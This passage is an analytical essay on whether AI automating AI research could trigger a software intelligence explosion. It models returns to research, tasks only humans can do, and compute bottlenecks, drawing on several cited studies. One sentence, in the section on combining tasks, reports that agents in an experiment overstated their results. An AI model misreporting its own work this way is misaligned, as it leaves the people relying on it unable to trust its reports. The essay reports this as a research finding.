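The assumption is safest for β, because how hard the next idea is to find depends mostly on the subject. But β could still rise because, as Davidson and Houlden point out, AI systems that fall short of full automation will already have found some of the easier improvements by the time their successors take over. The historical data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from added compute.

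There is more reason to doubt that λ would carry over. It measures the effect of adding people who work side by side, but AI researchers can also work faster, and a researcher who thinks twice as fast does not duplicate anyone's work. In Davidson and Houlden's simple model of research, thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times faster, while the same researchers thinking thirty times as fast make it 5.5 times faster. With their median parameters, the quantity that must exceed one is 1.2 if all software gains go into running more copies, and would be 2 if they all went into speed. However, copies of a single model may tend to have the same ideas, which would make λ lower than for people with different educations.

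Both exponents may also be wrong at the scale of an explosion. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones wrote the equation for an economy in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and that an explosion would raise research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on parallel work, a gap that Trammell's parallelization technology is meant to fill.

Ho and Whitfill propose settling more of this with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, raises a strong objection to relying on such experiments in the near term. Present AI agents probably cannot do all of AI research, so their returns will diminish as they run out of work they can do. Experiments that found this would provide little evidence about agents that could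 do everything.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The step from A to L requires another assumption. If software improves only by reducing the compute needed to run AI researchers, then L = C·A is nearly a simple count of researchers. But most estimates of r measure training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can use more efficient training to produce a more capable model, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues can keep the same equation only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

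Tadepalli objects to the underlying idea that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. If research labor is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Ho and Whitfill similarly say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little.

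This objection can make an explosion more or less likely, depending on how the software improves. Suppose each doubling of A is worth m doublings of the workforce, so that L = C·A^m. The same substitution as before gives an exponent of 1+mλ−β, and growth explodes if r is greater than 1/m. If better researchers are worth more than additional ones, m is above one for gains in capability, and an r of 0.6 could be enough. If software mostly makes models of the same quality cheaper to run, and running more copies adds little, m is below one and the threshold rises.

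Davidson and Houlden's first correction is an estimate of m. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so they use 2. If m were 1 and the other steps were unchanged, their median would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and the forecast would become a fizzle.

They also check the result by counting only gains in the efficiency of running models. They find that r is between 1 and 2, and take this as a sign that an explosion is fairly likely even without gains in capability. But this check leaves out the last three corrections in the main estimate, for experiment compute, the scale of hardware and worsening returns, which together reduce r by 70%. If the same corrections applied here, r would be between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for an explosion in their model therefore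 depends mostly on AI researchers becoming better, and less on there being more of them.

Full automation removes part of Tadepalli's objection. If AI can do every task as well as the people who now do it, each added copy is another expert rather than another student. The objection still applies if later ideas require researchers better than any who exist today, because more copies of the same quality would not find them. Tadepalli proposes dividing research into tasks and letting quantity replace quality only within each task, so that doing a task outstandingly well counts the same as doing it adequately at a lower cost. This is a weaker assumption, though some tasks, such as choosing which idea to pursue, may not satisfy it either.

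In Tadepalli's model, tasks that AI cannot do can also hold back research, but once AI can do every task, only the efficiency of AI labor matters. His estimate of 1.07 is therefore the one that applies after full automation. It means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI labor about 2.1 times as efficient. Growth would stay steady if efficiency exactly doubled.

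## Human labor that remains when research is partly automated

While AI can do only some research tasks, people have to do the rest, and AI progress does little to increase the number of people. How much this fixed input limits research depends on how well abundant work on the automated tasks can make up for scarce human work on the others.

AI can completely replace human labor within a single kind of work, so a fixed number of programmers stops mattering once AI supplies nearly all the programming. But one kind of work cannot fully replace another. A laboratory with unlimited code but nobody able to judge which experiments are worth running will make little progress. Economists represent this by modeling output as the result of many complementary tasks, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019).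 Tadepalli cites them to show that rapid progress on some tasks cannot sustain growth while essential tasks lag behind. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks become cheap, the others take up most of the time and money and determine how fast the whole grows. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these slower tasks weak links, and argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that they limit the growth explosion that automation might otherwise bring.

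### The ceiling on research

Tadepalli applies this approach to AI research itself. In his model, people can do every task and AI can do a share α (alpha) of them. A laboratory has a fixed staff, L, and a fixed stock of chips whose AI researchers together do the work of X people. On a task that AI can do, human and AI labor simply add up. On the others, only human labor counts. If r(i) is the labor that goes into task i, total research effort is

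R = ( ∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

where the integral runs over all tasks and σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks, lies between zero and one. The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5. Both exponents are then −1, and R is the harmonic mean of the labor on each task. Average speed on a journey works the same way. A cyclist who rides half the distance at 10 kilometers an hour cannot average more than 20 for the whole trip, however fast the other half goes.

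Suppose AI can do half the tasks and AI labor is unlimited. The automated half no longer holds anything up, which doubles research effort, just as it doubled the cyclist's average speed. The staff who used to do those tasks also move to the other half, so each remaining task has twice as many people on it, and this doubles research effort again. The laboratory can therefore do at most four times as much research as its staff could alone. For any α and σ, the ceiling is

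L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −2, so research can reach at most 100 times the human level if 90% of the tasks are automated, and 10,000 times if 99% are.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If tasks could not replace one another (σ = 0), only reassigning staff would help, and automating 90% of the tasks could raise research to at most ten times the human level. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers, the ceiling would be about 370 times the human level. That value comes from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and nobody has measured σ for the tasks inside an AI laboratory.

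Research effort approaches the ceiling only when AI labor is plentiful. The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the staff could do alone, with σ at 0.5.

| AI labor compared with staff | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |

A hundredfold increase in AI labor adds almost nothing when AI can do only half the tasks. Automating the last tenth of the work also adds almost nothing when AI supplies ten times the staff's labor, because the laboratory has only eleven times its original labor regardless of how it divides the work.

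The first column also shows how fast the accumulable share, s, can fall while the loop is running. With half the tasks automated and equal amounts of AI and human labor, each has a weight of 50% in research effort. AI labor's weight falls to 9% when there is ten times as much of it as human labor, and to 1% when there is a hundred times as much.

### Why an explosion needs both efficiency and capability

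An explosion requires a laboratory to move down and to the right in the table at the same time. Tadepalli ties both movements to the software level, A. AI labor grows in proportion to A^η, an effect he calls efficiency. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ), an effect he calls capability, so the ceiling rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)).

In the long run, research effort follows whichever of the two rises more slowly. Let m be the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). Putting research effort in place of L in Jones's idea equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λm−β), which rises with A only if λm is greater than β. Both of these must therefore hold:

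efficiency: λη/β > 1

capability: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Each left-hand side is a kind of returns to research. When cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency returns are the number of times AI labor doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles.

Very fast progress toward either the efficiency condition or the capability condition cannot make up for slow progress toward the other. If only the efficiency condition holds, the number of AI researchers grows, but they end up waiting for people to do the tasks AI cannot. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do almost every task, but the laboratory has to spread its AI labor ever more thinly over them.

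In Tadepalli's model, the automated share of research approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so human researchers remain both fixed and essential. Growth can still explode, because AI progress keeps shrinking the part of research that needs them. The capability condition therefore adds to the criterion of accumulability, since one has to ask both whether AI progress increases the supply of an essential input and whether it reduces the need for that input.

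### How fast automation has to advance

The 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on networks of research fields also uses a task model to study the speed of automation, which Tadepalli treats as the counterpart of capability growth. If the returns to research, r, are 1, steady growth requires research effort, and therefore the ceiling on it, to double each time the software level doubles. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling doubles when the human-only share falls by 29%, so AI must take over 29% of the remaining human work with every doubling of software. If software doubles every nine months, AI must take over 37% of the remaining human work each year.

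The percentage applies to the remaining work, so the human share must fall from 100% to 63% in the first year, then to 40% and 25% in the next two. A laboratory that automated a tenth of the original work each year would fall short of this rate for eight years and exceed it only in the ninth and tenth.

If AI never learns to do some tasks, or if a law reserves them for people, the ceiling on research effort eventually stops rising. Research effort then becomes constant, and growth fizzles however efficient AI becomes. But this can take a long time. If 1% of research always needs people and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 10,000 times the human level. With abundant AI labor and r equal to 1, software would then have to improve ten-thousandfold before its growth rate fell back to its pre-automation level. If people kept 10% of the work, a hundredfold improvement would be enough. A permanent human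 share therefore rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but not a burst of progress that would be hard to tell apart from one while it lasted.

Tadepalli's model also assumes that AI can either do a task alone or not do it at all. In practice a person often checks the result, and needing a little human time on every task can limit research more than needing a lot on a few. If checking takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, a laboratory can do at most ten times as much research as before, even if AI does everything else. If people instead do a tenth of the tasks entirely and AI does the rest, the human time required is the same at first, but the ceiling is 100 times the original level when σ is 0.5. The laboratory can then partly compensate for doing relatively less of the human tasks by doing much more of the automated ones, which it can't do when every task needs a person.

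### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli uses the same value for efficiency returns, 1.07, that would apply after full automation. The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He infers them from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and ignores the rest, which comes from more training compute.

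Together, these figures imply that software progress alone lets AI take over about 69% of the remaining human work each year. At the rate laboratories have been adding staff, and with σ at 0.61, the capability condition requires less than 30%. The capability returns are therefore 3.45, far above the threshold, while the efficiency returns are barely above it.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values for the six inputs to his calculation. The capability condition held in 85% of the draws and the efficiency condition in 56%. Both held in 49%, and those draws produced an explosion. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak. A more robust result is that efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the draws.

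The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, while σ and the distribution of task lengths account for about 2% each. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The published estimates differ enough to cover both cases. One, based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, would by itself put the efficiency returns at 1.36. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of training, would put them at 0.1.

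The remaining human tasks look less likely to prevent an explosion than a shortage of AI labor does, but this depends heavily on task length being a good measure of difficulty. Choosing a research direction might take an experienced scientist an afternoon and still be beyond a model that can finish a week of programming. If even a few short tasks stay out of reach, the human share stops shrinking and the ceiling stops rising, however long the time horizon becomes. The horizon may also become a less reliable guide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

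### How much of the work people still do

OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving the code that runs trained models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

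These figures allow a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate. Between March and October, the share of these tasks that agents failed to complete fell from 77% to 54%. At that pace, it would fall by a little under half in a year. If software accounts for the same fraction of this decline as it does of the growth in time horizons, the capability returns would be about 0.8, and human labor would prevent an explosion after all. The check is crude because it uses two dates and one range of task lengths, and staff may have given the agents harder work as they improved. Even so, the gap between 0.8 and 3.45 is a reason not to treat the capability condition as safely met.

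Completing a task may also still take some human time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. In the checking example above, this kind of human time capped research at ten times the human level.

OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a working year of 250 days, probably the same order of magnitude as the researcher's pay, though the AI presumably costs OpenAI less than list price. Spending on AI labor thus seems to be catching up with spending on people. If the laboratory divides its budget efficiently, this would give AI labor a substantial weight in research effort.

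Anthropic has tried to measure the automated share directly. For its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the company's model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The resulting measure is close to the α that Tadepalli's model needs, but he could not use it because the company published only totals, without the task list or the ratings. If the weights reflect how staff spend their time now, the measure will also understate the automated share, because a task that AI has completely taken over counts for almost nothing.

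Task-by-task measures may also miss the work of combining tasks. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this by asking models to invent a training method that improved performance as much as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but the best result achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The agents also overstated their results, so a person would have had to check them.

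This is what one would expect if agents are good at most of the steps but held back by a few weak links. However, they were compared with a paper that had succeeded, and most human researchers trying to invent a new method with the same budget would probably not match it either. The results also concern a single method. In a broader test with a similar result, Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

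### The productivity gain that the loop needs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop, so they don't have to count tasks. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In their data, a 1% rise in the software level adds about 0.065 points to the score. They assume that a 1% rise in research effort eventually yields 1% better software, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, adopting Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

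To estimate the observed gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are 16 points apart. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point.

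Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but this is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because the 9% is an average over a period when AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come within the latest ten points, the gain would already be about 15% per point. The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate they list puts software progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such spending made up 5% of research budgets and kept growing at that rate, total research effort would be rising much faster than they assume, and the threshold would be about 21%.

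METR has also examined Anthropic from the inside and found that it is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this finding. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Growth in Anthropic's staff and chips could also explain part of the doubling.

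People who agree on how productive AI makes researchers can still disagree about how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a fivefold speedup of research labor would be enough. The larger figure makes sense only if something other than labor, such as compute for experiments, largely determines the pace of research.

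## Compute for experiments and training runs

Researchers need chips to test new ways of training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of its released models and 90% for experiments. Better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, but it is much less clear that the same chips can also run more experiments. Tadepalli notes that experiment compute could slow progress but leaves the problem to later work.

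### The ceiling on research speed

Suppose research effort F combines experiment compute E and cognitive labor L through the constant-elasticity production function

F = [αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of compute, and ρ (rho) equals (σ−1)/σ. When the elasticity of substitution σ is one, ρ is zero, and the formula becomes the simple multiplication of inputs behind the accumulable share. When σ is below one, ρ is negative and a fixed E puts a ceiling on F. To find the ceiling, measure both inputs as multiples of their present amounts, so that E, L and F all start at 1. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, which leaves

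F → α^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ) if the weights are equal

With ρ at −0.4 (σ about 0.71), research effort can reach at most 2^2.5, or about 6, times today's level. With ρ at −0.2 (σ about 0.83), the limit is 2^5, or 32, times today's level. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15 from studies of other parts of the economy, which corresponds to limits between about 2 and 100 times today's level.

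The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's when only cognitive labor grows and the weights are equal.

| Cognitive labor | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

If λ is below one, the speed of progress rises less than proportionally with research effort. With λ at 0.6, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress only 8 times faster.

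As with tasks that only people can do, growth slows as research effort nears the ceiling. It returns to its rate before automation once the software level has risen by a factor equal to the ceiling raised to the power r. If r is 1 and ρ is −0.4, that happens after a gain of about sixfold. This is consistent with an argument from Epoch AI, quoted by Forethought, that a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient if chips and thinking in AI research replace each other only as easily as machines and workers do in US manufacturing. One study put σ for US manufacturing at 0.7.

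The formula also helps with the dispute between Anthropic and Redwood Research over how much faster progress would be if researchers became more productive. If speed is proportional to effort and the weights are equal, Anthropic's figure of a fortyfold productivity gain for a doubling of speed corresponds to a ρ of about −1 and a speedup ceiling of about 2. Redwood's figure of a fivefold gain corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. But a function with no ceiling fits just as well if labor has a weight of 0.19 in Anthropic's case and 0.43 in Redwood's. Distinguishing a low weight from a hard limit requires knowing how the value of extra labor changes as labor becomes abundant, which a single pair of productivity and speed figures cannot show.

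### Estimates from laboratory spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ for AI research. They first work out what an explosion would require if AI could do all the thinking and compute stayed fixed. If σ is above one, r has to exceed one. If σ is exactly one, r multiplied by labor's weight has to exceed one. If σ is below one, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a constant human staff could produce an explosion without help from AI, which they consider implausible.

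Their method is to watch how companies respond to prices. Over the past decade, calculations have become much cheaper while researchers have not. A company that can replace careful thought with extra experiments should respond by buying far more compute per employee. A company that needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions should barely respond. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the production function gives

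ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by σ%.

Whitfill and Wu applied this model to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, defined as research compute divided by the compute used to train its main models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless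 without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because prices fell in the first and rose in the second. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment of fixed size costs half as much, but an experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest run costs five times as much. In the first version, companies bought more compute per employee because its price fell, while in the second they bought more despite a rising price because they could not do without it.

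| Sample or method | σ, research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks. That is fair for the right-hand column, but in the last row the estimate of σ for research compute is below one, where an explosion is impossible in their model. The standard error is about 0.12, so the estimate is also compatible with a σ of exactly one.

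The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments per company constant by assumption. Training compute appears on both sides of the regression, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative wages, not on how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though that estimate may draw the line between the two differently.

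### Compute's weight in research effort

Ho and Whitfill avoid the problem of σ by setting it to one, then estimate the weight on compute. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute was 59% of the two combined. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and some other research costs, raises compute's share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use two thirds. If AI labor is the only input that grows with the software level, the accumulable share is one third, which is why their correction cuts every estimate of r by two thirds.

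The correction reduces Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. Even the top of the range for language models, 3.21, falls to just above one. They also estimated r directly from OpenAI's inputs. In logarithmic terms, OpenAI's compute grew by about 1.3 a year (nearly fourfold) and its staff by about 0.85 (more than twofold), while software improved by about 1.1 (threefold). Weighting compute at two thirds gives an average input growth of 1.15 and an r of 0.95, which the correction reduces to 0.32.

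The true weights may differ, because laboratories racing to hire may be unable to find enough good researchers at any reasonable wage. In that case, labor's weight is larger than its share of spending. But labor's weight would have to rise from a third to more than half to get from 0.63 to one.

### Cheaper experiments

The correction treats experiments as a fixed input because the number of chips is fixed. Forethought objects that research needs experiments, and that compute matters only because it makes them possible. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If so, effective experiment compute accumulates even when the number of chips doesn't change.

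The consequences are large. Let experiments grow in proportion to the software level A, as AI labor does, so that research effort is F(AE, AC), where C is the compute that runs AI researchers. Doubling both inputs of the constant-elasticity function doubles its output, so A can be moved outside:

dA/dt = δ F(AE, AC)^λ A^(1−β) = δ F(E, C)^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is the same as when labor was the only input, and the condition no longer depends on σ. An explosion is possible even if chips and cognitive labor are perfect complements, because the two grow together.

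| σ | Number of experiments fixed | Experiments grow in proportion to A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | no explosion | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labor's weight above 1 | r above 1 |
| Above 1 | r above 1 | r above 1 |

If β is positive, the conditions imply that Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ matter only if better software does not produce more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu answer that software improvements do not change their count of near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms make experiments and the main training run more productive in the same proportion, so a laboratory can run the same number of experiments at, say, 1% of the scale of the main run. Each position is correct for a different kind of experiment. Testing whether a change helps a model of GPT-2's quality takes less compute every year, but testing whether it helps the best model the laboratory can now train does not.

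Forethought replies that small experiments may be enough if researchers learn to extrapolate from them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some support. It catalogs 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both open models, and estimates the computation used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. All the experiments for the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, ran on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations required negligible computation because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need no full training run to confirm the result. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

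Those figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and companies such as OpenAI do not publish most of what they do. Small experiments can also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) discusses an influential 2020 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which was wrong partly because its inventors had derived it from small models. A later rule, known as Chinchilla, corrected it, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency at 2023 levels of compute.

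Barnett's data also give a rough estimate of how much experiments must grow as the frontier advances. Excluding innovations that needed almost no calculation, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Over the same period, the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, and software made each calculation about three times as productive each year. Effective compute, which includes these software gains, therefore grew about 7.6-fold a year for experiments and 13.5-fold for training runs, so each 1% of growth at the frontier went with about 0.78% growth in the size of experiments. If the chips stay fixed and software improves by 1%, the laboratory has 1% more effective compute but each experiment needs 0.78% more, so it can run about 0.2% more experiments.

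On this estimate, experiment compute is about one fifth accumulable. With compute's weight at two thirds and σ at one, this raises the accumulable share from 0.33 to about 0.48, and an explosion requires an r above 2.1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is just below that threshold, although their range extends well above it. If σ is below one, the slower-growing input limits the rate of progress, and r would have to exceed about 4.5.

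The true response could be higher than one fifth, because researchers may have run larger experiments simply because they had the chips. Barnett expects that people with little compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. But his figures mostly omit validation at full scale, which could make the true response lower.

Efficiency in running finished models lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but most experiments depend on efficiency in training. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to separate the two, with each kind of progress helping to produce the other. If training efficiency improved much more slowly, a laboratory could have ever more AI researchers waiting for experiments that still needed about as much compute as before. The laboratory would presumably move chips from running researchers to running experiments, but this would be a one-time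 gain. If the chips were evenly divided at the start, the move could at most double the number of experiments.

### Past changes in the ratio of compute to labor

Strong complementarity also implies that the share of an efficient laboratory's research budget spent on chips fell steadily over the last decade as chips became plentiful. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1 times a year over that period, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. If staff grew 2.5 times a year throughout, which is the middle of the recent range, compute per employee rose about 140-fold. With ρ at −0.4, that would have shifted the balance of weights from compute toward labor by a factor of 140^0.4, or about 7. If the two have equal weights now, compute must have had a weight of about 88% ten years ago, and an efficient laboratory would have spent that share of its research budget on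 chips.

An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 means that compute per employee rose faster than the relative price of compute fell, so compute took a growing share of spending. This is strong evidence against a low ceiling set by the raw amount of compute.

Rising spending on compute is much weaker evidence against a ceiling set by near-frontier experiments, because we would expect spending to rise under such a ceiling too. If a company's research compute grows as fast as the compute used in its training runs, the number of these experiments stays the same while its staff multiply, and the company has to spend more on chips just to maintain that number.

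Forethought has a separate historical argument for this version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. The argument would be stronger if it used the compute of individual laboratories, which run the relevant experiments and have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole. It also takes the steady measured rate of algorithmic progress at face value. Part of that progress may have come from the growth of training runs and would have continued even with fewer experiments, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues investigate.

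Other objections to a low ceiling concern the quality of the labor. Factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, often when the ratio of workers to machines varies only about twofold, so they provide little evidence about workers who think faster or better. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee. A sixfold speedup is already about the ceiling for unlimited labor when ρ is −0.4, though none of the respondents has seen such a laboratory. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments and abandon bad ones sooner, but those savings have a limit if every surviving idea needs at least one large test.

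Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the choice within this range makes little difference until cognitive labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The choice seems to matter earlier in the table of ceilings, where a thousand times today's labor gives 10 times today's research effort at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

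### Training compute

The chips that train the final model are a separate input. A laboratory could run every experiment it wanted and still have to train the resulting model on a fixed cluster. In the simplest account, capability depends on effective training compute, which is the software level multiplied by physical training compute. Better software can then make up for any shortage of chips, and a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in the size of the cluster.

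*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adds the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to software progress. In the long run, the software level then grows at r times the growth rate of experiment compute. Because training compute and experiment compute have grown at about the same rate, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. OpenAI's spending projections imply slower compute growth after about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend suggests, and would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than that trend suggests.

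Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption rules out a software explosion. Their evidence tests a different part of the model, the link from training compute to capability. They compared language models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, where the algorithms are nearly the same, and found that the time horizon rises fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. The largest models fell slightly below the trend, though by less after a correction for how the developers had divided compute between model size and data. These results support the link, but the same pattern would appear if researchers' thinking drove software progress.

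When Whitfill and colleagues include human staff, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They give labor a weight of two thirds, the weight Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, but swapping the weights changes the result by only a few points. If AI labor has a weight of one third and r is 0.95, software grows by 0.93% for each 1% of growth in experiment compute. Halving compute growth still halves software growth unless r multiplied by the accumulable share exceeds one, because the loop only amplifies the effect of new chips, as in the invented laboratory with a growing stock of chips.

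### Algorithms that need scale

The simple account assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for language models. They took a small modern Transformer, removed recent improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements, including the switch to Transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for other innovations still gave less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, whereas earlier work had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

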